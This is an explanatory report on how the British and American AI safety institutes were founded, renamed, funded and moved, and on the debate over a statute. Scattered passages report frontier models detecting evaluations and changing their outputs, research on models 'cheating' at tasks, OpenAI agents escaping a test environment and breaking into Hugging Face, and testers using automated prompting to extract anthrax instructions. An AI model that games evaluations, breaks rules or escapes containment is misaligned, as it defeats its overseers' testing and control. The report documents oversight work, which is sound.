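# How national AI safety institutes were founded: legal basis, mandates and agency precedents

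## What the institutes are, and what founding without a statute means

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models for serious risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. These bodies are still known collectively as AI safety institutes, although the first two have changed their names. The British body has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name follows a wider change in terminology. *What AI's rebrand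 to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

Most of these bodies began with executive action, meaning that a president, minister or department used existing powers without a new act of the legislature. The alternative is a founding statute, an act that creates a body and sets its functions, leadership and powers. Executive action is fast. The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and had turned it into a permanent institute by November. But a later minister could perhaps remake such a body just as quickly, and it is an open question how far the choices of 2023 still bind the institutes.

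### Model evaluations, and why governments wanted their own

The institutes' central activity is the model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as helping with a cyberattack. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with the American center on DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Experts chose the questions, evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, and Scale then ran about 30 models on the set. The models were right about half the time, and the best of them about 67% of the time. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Such tests are meant to estimate "uplift", the help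 a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill.

An evaluation result is evidence about a model, not a licence. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of the British institute, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of safety-relevant properties and rules out treating them as pass/fail tests. The institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The document also acknowledges that testers may miss the limits of what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives a further reason for caution, citing findings that frontier models can detect with up to 80% accuracy that they are being evaluated, and adjust their outputs.

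Governments wanted to test AI models themselves partly because, in 2023, the companies that built the most advanced models also ran most of the tests on them. Nobody outside could verify the results, and there was no common standard of quality. Some tests also need knowledge that companies do not have. A tester may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is any good, and the British paper concluded that only governments could run evaluations touching on national security. Ministers also wanted to understand the technology before they wrote rules for it. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and the paper gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI.

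The founders also had an industrial motive. The paper presented the institute as a way to make Britain a hub for safety research and to speed the country's adoption of AI. Later governments that spoke more of growth and national advantage, and less of safety, were therefore taking up one of the founders' original aims.

### The pattern of the first institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that they shared a basic design. Each was a technical body inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but it had no general responsibility for AI policy and no power to regulate. All three planned evaluations as their core work, and they also did research, helped to develop standards and cooperated with other governments and with industry.

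Each institute also sat inside a host body, a department or agency whose legal powers, staff rules and budget it used. The British institute's host was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American institute sat in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce, and the Japanese one in an information-technology agency under the economy ministry.

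Araujo and colleagues thought that the lack of regulatory powers had helped the institutes stay small, hire specialists and avoid the political fights that regulation brings. The British and American institutes did recruit well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Irving in London and Paul Christiano in Washington. But the institutes resembled each other more in design than in output. By autumn 2024 only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from early 2024, does some of the same testing but differs from the institutes because, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out, it also enforces the EU AI Act.

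An institute that cannot compel developers to share their models depends on them to grant pre-deployment access, which is access to a model before its public release. In Britain, the leading companies had promised the prime minister priority access for the taskforce, but the institute's founding paper could only promise to "seek" the same for the institute. In the United States, access rests on signed agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and adds that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

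So voluntary access can work for years. But the number of evaluations does not show what happens when a developer prefers to withhold a model, because nobody publishes a count of withheld models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stresses that in Britain companies may withdraw their cooperation at any time. Companies mostly do not, and Araujo and colleagues suggested that this is because a company that refuses risks a stricter regime later. If that is right, access depends partly on a threat of legislation that the institutes do not control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) discusses another worry, that an institute that needs developers' goodwill may come to share their point of view and become less keen on tougher measures.

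### Who can rename, redirect or close an institute

The difference between executive action and a founding statute is easiest to see in five ordinary decisions about a public body.

| Decision | Body created by executive action | Body with a founding statute |
|---|---|---|
| Rename it | The minister or department, by announcement | The legislature, if the act fixes the name |
| Change its tasks | The minister or department, within the host body's legal powers | The legislature; the executive can set priorities among the functions in the act |
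| Dismiss its head | The minister or the head of the host body, under ordinary staff rules | Whoever the act names, on whatever grounds it allows |
| Cut its money | The host body, within what the legislature has voted; or the legislature | The legislature, and the host body too if the two share a budget |
| Close it | The minister or department | The legislature, which can also leave the act in place and vote no money |

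The events in the middle column have already happened. American officials have renamed their center twice. In April 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the government hired a new director for it and fired him within days. In July 2026 the British prime minister broke up the institute's host department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganization, *Machinery of Government changes*, covers the institute's move in one sentence. The British institute's funding is no more secure. The founding paper of 2023 promised it annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided it continued to show a need for the money, but such a promise does not bind later chancellors.

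The protections in the right-hand column are weaker than they may seem, because they depend on what the act contains. An act that lets the minister dismiss the body's head at will protects only the body, and since 2020 the US Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads from dismissal by the president. A legislature can also amend or repeal the act, but it has to do so openly and with a majority, which takes longer than an executive announcement. This is why supporters of an existing institute sometimes press for codification, in which the legislature writes into statute a body that the executive has already created.

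An institute without a statute of its own can still draw on the legal authority of its parent agency. The Department of Commerce set up the American institute inside NIST. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave NIST a good deal of work, but the institute stayed open after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It could do so because Congress had founded NIST's predecessor by statute in 1901, had since added AI to the agency's functions, and funds the agency every year. Federal law also lets NIST sign cooperative research agreements with companies. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* repeats a common simplification when it describes the institute as operating "under a presidential order". It was right to expect that politics would affect the institute, but this happened through the Department of Commerce rather than through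 the revocation of the order.

A British department, by contrast, usually has no founding act. Ministers run it under the common-law powers of the Crown and any acts that give them particular functions, and Parliament votes its funding. A prime minister can therefore dissolve the host department as well as move the institute, as happened in 2026, whereas an American president cannot abolish NIST by announcement.

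A host body's statute restricts expanding an institute's role more than reducing it. A commerce secretary who wanted CAISI to block the release of a model would need a legal power that NIST's own act does not supply. The secretary could stop any CAISI activity that no act requires just by instructing the center to end it.

### Remit, autonomy and reputation

An institute's remit is the set of tasks and subjects it is charged with, on paper and in practice. The written remit can be broad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assessments of adversaries' AI systems, and a duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, so its staff have to choose among these tasks, and their choices determine its remit in practice.

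Autonomy is a body's ability to choose its work, reach findings and publish them without a superior's approval. CAISSI sits inside NIST, whose head is also its acting director, and it renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, so the Associated Press's description of it as an independent division of the Commerce Department can mislead. A body can also have some of these abilities without the others. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had told the center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. An institute under such an order may still test freely and reach honest findings, but it no longer controls who learns of them.

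Reputation is what outside audiences believe about a body's competence and honesty. It is central to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's account of how agencies gain freedom of action. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he asked why, in the decades around 1900, the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture could launch programmes that politicians had not asked for, while the Interior Department mostly could not. All three had statutes, but the successful two, he argued, had built reputations for skills that nobody else could supply and had supporters in many different groups, which made overruling them politically damaging for elected politicians. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration, he distinguished four things that audiences judge about an agency: whether it gets results, has technical skill, has decent aims and follows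 proper procedure.

Those judgements can conflict. An AI safety institute that keeps its findings confidential may gain the trust of developers, who fear leaks, but lose the trust of scientists, who want to check the work. Carpenter's theory suggests that an institute could earn autonomy in practice that no law gives it. The theory may not fit the institutes well, though, because the agencies he studied served millions of farmers and mail users over decades. The institutes are three years old and deal directly with mostly a few companies and other officials.

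### Imprinting

The idea that founding conditions leave a lasting mark comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. In "Social Structure and Organizations" (1965), he observed that organizations of one type tend to appear in bursts, that they take the form the society of the time makes possible, and that many still have that form generations later. He suggested that the form may last because it is still the most efficient one, because habit, vested interests and a justifying ideology protect it, or because the organization faces so little competition that it can survive without being the best.

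Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more precisely in "Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory" (2013). By their definition, imprinting occurs when an organization picks up a feature from its surroundings during a short period of unusual openness to influence, and keeps that feature after the surroundings have changed a good deal.

The British institute shows how this could work in a government office. The taskforce's research team became the institute's core, and the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. People recruited for one kind of work tend to look for colleagues who can do the same. An institute then builds test suites, software and standard terms for access to models, all of which are easier to reuse than to replace. Outsiders form expectations too, as developers learn whom to call and what to hand over, and foreign institutes plan joint work around what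 their partner already does. After a year the AI Safety Institute was describing itself as a "cutting-edge start-up in government", and that sort of self-image shapes who applies for a job there.

The theory's weakness is that it is easy to apply after the fact. Nearly every organization has some old feature, which may survive because it is useful, as Stinchcombe first suggested. Marquis and Tilcsik also allow for later periods of openness, during a crisis or a reorganization, so a change can be explained as a new imprint. Persistence is good evidence of imprinting only where a feature stayed even though new leaders had a reason to drop it.

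### Three claims to test

*Founding functions persist through changes of name and government.* This is the imprinting claim, and the mission of the British institute seems to support it. In the first-year review, the mission was to give governments an "empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI. The institute has since changed its name and host department, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now refers to a "scientific understanding" of the risks. Mission statements are weak evidence, however, and the subjects of the institute's work have changed more than the wording. The founding paper made effects on society, such as bias and damage to democracy, one of four priorities for testing, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the switch from "safety" to "security" put concerns of that kind out of scope. The claim therefore covers functions,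 such as evaluation and research, but not every subject on the first list. It would be false if an institute stopped evaluating models, or handed the job to someone else, while it still had the staff and money to do it.

*Governments can use executive action to redirect an institute they created by executive action.* This is nearly a truism in law, but it could be false in practice, because staff may resign, developers may withhold models or legislators may object strongly enough to make a minister retreat. Even an unopposed change can be disruptive. When the prime minister broke up the British host department, the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned of more uncertainty and a loss of focus. A serious attempt at redirection that failed would be evidence against the claim. If governments redirected bodies with founding statutes just as easily, the lack of a statute would explain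 very little. The claim is also in tension with the one about persistence. Both can hold only if governments change what an institute studies, whom it answers to and what it publishes, but leave its basic functions alone.

*Reputation comes from published work and not from legal form.* The American center is an early test of this claim. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, and that OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give it more money and support. The center did not stop completely, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, after the reported order to stop. If developers and legislators keep trusting a center that publishes little, the claim is wrong for those audiences, though it might still hold for scientists and the public, who see only what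 the center publishes. The claim would also be wrong if an institute gained a statute and its reputation rose with no change in what it published, or if an institute published a great deal and outsiders discounted all of it because a minister could have blocked publication.

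## The United Kingdom: from taskforce to AI Security Institute

The British institute has served three prime ministers and, counting the taskforce it grew out of, has had four names. Parliament has never passed an act about it. A prime minister or technology secretary made each change, usually just by announcing it.

| Date | Change | Who decided | Form of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million | Rishi Sunak, prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, technology secretary | Announcement |
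| September 2023 | New name: Frontier AI Taskforce | Donelan's department | Announcement |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Sunak and Donelan | Announcement and a paper presented to Parliament |
| February 2025 | New name: AI Security Institute | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | Speech, then a written statement to Parliament |
| July 2026 | Move to the Cabinet Office | Andy Burnham, prime minister | Reorganization of departments |

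### A taskforce with a line to the prime minister

Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce that Sunak and Donelan set up to deal with these models had a broader job than the later institute. Besides working on safety, it was to strengthen Britain's own capabilities in AI and find uses for the technology in public services. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, treats the taskforce as the institute's direct forerunner.

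In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as chair. That spring he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". He reported directly to Sunak and Donelan, whereas the head of a small unit in a British department would normally answer to a senior official. This let the taskforce get decisions quickly and probably helped it recruit. But the arrangement depended on Sunak's personal interest, and no rule obliged the next prime minister to continue it.

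By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" usually refers to the most advanced models. The taskforce's advisory board included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

In November Donelan turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute through a command paper, which a minister formally presents to Parliament but which does not require a vote. The change took effect the day the paper was published. According to the UK government's paper, only the taskforce's research and evaluations went to the institute, while the department continued to look for public-sector uses of AI and build national capability as ordinary policy work.

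Despite its name, the institute was legally a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no legal existence apart from the department. Its contracts were the department's, and the technology secretary answered for it in Parliament.

### What the founding paper asked for

Under its founding paper, the institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

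The institute was to evaluate models' effects on society and measure how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime or make a biological or chemical weapon. Testers would also attack models' safeguards to see whether they held, and look for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as a model deceiving an overseer or copying itself. In research, the institute was to choose projects that universities and companies were neglecting. Suggested projects included studying why evaluators underestimate what models can do and developing techniques for finding bias in training data.

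Under its third function, the institute could act as an intermediary for information from AI companies. Competition law and trade secrets discourage these companies from sharing information with one another, and they had no clear channel for sharing it with the government either. The institute also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI, chaired by Bengio.

All of this exchange was to be voluntary, because the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Ministers hoped that developers would act on its findings, but gave it no power to act against those that did not.

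Two details of the paper's wording mattered later. First, it said the institute would perform the three functions "initially" and could adjust its activities within its mission, so ministers could change the emphasis without a formal amendment. Second, it defined "AI safety" as understanding and preventing harms of almost any kind, deliberate or accidental, from physical injury to economic loss, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, damage and theft. Both were in scope, but security was much narrower.

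### The renaming of February 2025

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Peter Kyle became technology secretary. On 14 February 2025 he announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Parliament received formal notice ten days later, in a written statement and in a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee.

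In these documents "security" mainly meant protecting the country from people who misuse AI, a change from its meaning in 2023. The UK government's written statement gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. The last two had not been named before, and a criminal misuse team would study such crimes jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The statement also named partners in defence and intelligence, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The founding paper had already promised to draw on such experts, so the partnerships made an existing plan firmer. Cybercrime was also among that paper's first examples of misuse in 2023, so the OECD's entry is mistaken in saying that the renaming broadened the mandate to include AI-enabled cyber threats.

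Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. Bias would be left to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. The founding paper had not covered freedom of speech, so Kyle was ruling out work the institute had never been assigned. He may have had an American audience in mind. President Trump had taken office less than four weeks earlier, and his vice president, JD Vance, criticised European governments over free speech at the same Munich conference.

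Kyle also wrote in his letter that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models wherever they came from, whether open (available for anyone to download) or closed. The written statement of the same day describes the task without using that word. The letter reflects the legal position more accurately, because a minister could tell the institute what to test.

The government nevertheless presented the renaming as a clarification. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities on which the staff had "always focussed". The press release, which the defence trade association ADS reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change" and Hogarth as saying that its focus had been on security from the start. The original advisory board included intelligence and security officials, which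 supports Hogarth's claim. But the same release presents national security and crime prevention as founding principles of Britain's approach "from today", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing was changing.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of the large technology companies, focused its objection on the defence partnership rather than the loss of bias research. In the institute's statement, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She feared that superficial testing in the name of security would lead to such systems being judged safe before they were ready for military use. She wanted independent evaluation of the kind engineers apply to safety-critical equipment, insulated from partnerships with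 industry.

Kyle told Parliament that working with AI developers allowed the government to run scientifically informed tests of new capabilities. This answers the question of access but not Khlaaf's point about insulation. The release that announced the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on using AI in public services and science. Another unit of the department had negotiated the agreement, but the same minister was now responsible for both a commercial relationship with Anthropic and the body that tested its models.

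### Whether the work changed

The institute's work before and after February 2025 is better evidence of its priorities than the ministers' descriptions. Its first full set of results, in May 2024, covered five unnamed models. Staff tested the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skill, their ability to act autonomously and how well their safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them. At the end of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, again mainly on biology, cyber skills and software development. None of these tests centred on bias, so Kyle and Hogarth were largely right about the institute's main evaluations. But "always" was an exaggeration, because an early progress report had included a small case study of bias in models' answers.

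The institute's research agenda, published in May 2025, three months after the renaming, listed cyber misuse, dangerous science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its risks. It also listed "human influence" and "societal resilience", under which much of the older work on society continued. In 2025, researchers from the institute helped run a study of what makes AI models persuasive, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with the models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included a survey in which a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year. The founding paper's section on society had included manipulation, democracy and psychological effects. Of that section's main subjects, only bias and discrimination clearly disappeared.

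After the institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, it spent more on alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Alignment is close to the centre of what researchers meant by "AI safety" before governments took up the phrase. In October 2024, before the name change, the institute had opened a £4 million grant round for research on "systemic" safety, meaning society's ability to cope with problems such as deepfakes or the failure of AI in hospitals and banks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million with Canadian, philanthropic and corporate partners.

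This was consistent with Kyle's statement, which also cited a warning in Bengio's international report that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's recent work also covers the first kind of risk. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's research on "cheating", which it defines as a model pursuing something outside its task or breaking rules it was given. The findings suggest that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about giving the institute binding powers, the UK government listed the institute's subjects as cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Three of these four were in the 2023 paper.

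The renaming removed one subject from the institute's work, added another, and changed which departments it worked with most closely. The institute continued its evaluation and research. A minister could have redirected it further by the same means. This moderate redirection met little resistance, but that does not show how the staff or the developers would react to a drastic one.

### The evaluations of 2026

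The institute has built its reputation mostly on testing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile republished by The Indian Express, describes four of its experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused a direct request, but it produced a list of materials and a recipe after the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest model. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to repair the safeguard and reports back. According to the profile, the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

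Such results show that experts can defeat the safeguards. An ordinary criminal might not be able to, which is one reason to measure how long an attack takes. The results also help developers. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us", which gives them a practical reason to cooperate without any legal duty.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its ability to find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The institute had no more legal standing in 2026 than in 2023, so this supports the claim that reputation comes from published work and not from legal form. The support is limited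 because the institute also has far more money than its counterparts, and its early access to Mythos gave it results that few others could have produced.

That access proved insecure. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June in which a minister said that the institute had been one of a handful of organizations to see Mythos and a related model, Fable, before release. The next speaker replied that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the record of a July hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in the preceding weeks.

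Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access. Press reports also said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

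On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan's warning that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states more directly that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. The institute's record did not prevent the September decision, whether Anthropic or the White House made it.

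### In the Cabinet Office: money, staff and leaders

By then Andy Burnham had also abolished the institute's original department, on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office took over the institute, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to the UK government's fact sheet. The institute therefore still shares a department with officials whose job is to spread the use of AI. Narayan, whom Burnham invited to attend cabinet, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department.

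Hogarth, still the institute's chair, objected in public. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports his warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. At the end of November, the website that carried *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of the abolished department.

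Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI in 2023, so he and Hogarth both personally link the institute to its founding. The New York Times put the staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and the government's backing at £360 million. That sum must cover several years. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), reports that the American center's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British annual budget, which implies that Britain spends some $80 million, or about £60 million, a year. Labour governments have so far added to the institute's funding. In October, ahead of its budget, the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against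 AI risks*, which equals about two years' spending at the present rate.

The move has brought the institute closer to the prime minister than at any time since Sunak left office. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that, in the institute's view, AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute published its letter of advice to him the same day, at his request. It will also prepare details of new international standards for discussion by the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute has considerable influence for a body without legal powers, and that influence comes from Burnham's interest, much as Hogarth's access in 2023 came from Sunak's.

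### The promised act

Proposals to strengthen the institute began before Labour took office. In May 2024 the Commons science committee praised the institute's growing team but, according to Research Professional News, expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models. Labour promised in its election manifesto that summer to introduce binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful AI. The King's Speech in July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in looser terms and named no bill. In November Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body with its own leadership that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

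The government made the promise official in January 2025. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) summarises a commitment to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult "shortly" on binding rules for developers. The statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so it would have made the institute permanent in law without necessarily giving it the power to demand models. Any compulsion would have come from the separate rules.

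When Kyle wrote to Parliament about the new name five weeks later, he did not mention a statute, and the government's later answers about one grew vaguer. In March 2025 Clark, a junior technology minister, still spoke of an "ambition" to bring forward legislation on the most powerful systems (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Guardian then reported that ministers were delaying the bill by at least a year so that it could also deal with copyright. In July an MP asked Clark directly whether the institute would get statutory powers. The government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment about the institute.

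No such bill had appeared by autumn 2026, after a change of prime minister and two changes of technology secretary or equivalent. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress towards one under Burnham. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in September to prohibit artificial superintelligence, but it lacked government support, and such bills rarely become law.

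Pressure from committees increased after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that the institute "has no statutory power". The committee wanted a single AI regulator, which ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes as an independent body with a statutory basis and the power to impose sanctions.

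Narayan answered in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He proposed using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

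In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to halt their deployment. Byrne's committee, renamed to match the new department, asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains how the committee wanted to divide responsibilities. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator, rather than the institute, would enforce the limits.

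### Arguments for and against a statute

The first argument for an act is that it could make the institute more independent of ministers. Kyle could tell the institute what to test, Burnham could move it to another department, and it has no legal right to publish over a minister's objection. An act could give it that right, protect the director from dismissal and require regular reports to Parliament. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official economic forecaster, is already a statutory adviser of this general kind.

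Accountability to Parliament is also part of the case for an act, and the institute's own conduct has given supporters an example. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in September 2026 that the institute had taken almost two months to respond properly to a request to meet MPs, and had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. A statutory duty to report would give MPs regular access to the institute that did not depend on its availability or a minister's goodwill, though it would not make officials answer letters faster.

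Compelled access is the other main argument, and the events of 2026 both strengthened and weakened it. They showed that a developer can leave the institute out of testing without breaking any British law. Byrne's committee added that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither the disclosure of incidents nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. But most leading developers are American, and the reported obstacle in September was a request from the US government. A British act could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less effect on a model offered only to selected partners, or on a company that the US government has told not to share.

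Opponents of an early statute can argue that the institute adapts faster without one. Labour promised an act in 2024 but has not introduced a bill in Parliament, and the institute has since added criminal misuse, alignment grants and research on cheating without anyone having to amend a list of functions. An act could preserve much of this flexibility by stating the institute's functions broadly, but broader functions would give less protection against a minister who wants to change its priorities.

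The arguments for and against a statute are more evenly balanced on hiring. Byrne's committee attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent. Researchers who could earn more in industry may prefer a small technical team to a regulator that has to handle inspections and appeals. Yet Hogarth's warning about reorganizations suggests that the lack of a statute also causes the institute to lose staff, and an arm's-length body might have more freedom over pay than a part of the Cabinet Office.

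The strongest reason for caution is probably the risk of losing developers' cooperation. Useful testing often requires more than a copy of the model, because testers need engineers to answer questions and companies to fix the problems they find. A company under compulsion might respond through its lawyers and provide the minimum. Separating the institute from the regulator, as Byrne's committee proposes, is meant to avoid this, but developers would know that evidence they gave the institute could reach a body able to stop a release. Separation alone would also not make the institute independent. If Parliament created the regulator but passed no provisions on the institute, the evidence for stopping a model would come from a part of the Cabinet Office that the prime minister could still instruct, move or close.

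## The United States: an institute founded inside a standards agency

The American institute began with a press release, unlike Britain's, which had a founding paper that set out its functions. The presidential order often credited with creating the American institute does not mention it.

### What the founding texts contain

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and does not mention an AI safety institute. It comes closest in its statement of principles, which calls for "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" to test AI systems before use. The order did provide for other new bodies. It established a White House AI Council, and it told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security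 Board and the health department to set up a task force.

NIST's work under the order was mostly writing guidance. The commerce secretary, "acting through" NIST's director, had 270 days to produce a supplement on generative AI to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies published in January 2023. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and write procedures for developers to use in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. The Department of Energy, not NIST, was to build the government's own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical dangers.

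The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release from the day of the signing, *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities in Historic Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, lists NIST's new tasks and does not mention an institute either. The institute first appears two days later, in the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). By then the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was in England for the Bletchley Park summit with Vice President Kamala Harris. Rishi Sunak had announced his plan for a British institute the week before, so the Americans probably wanted to bring something comparable.

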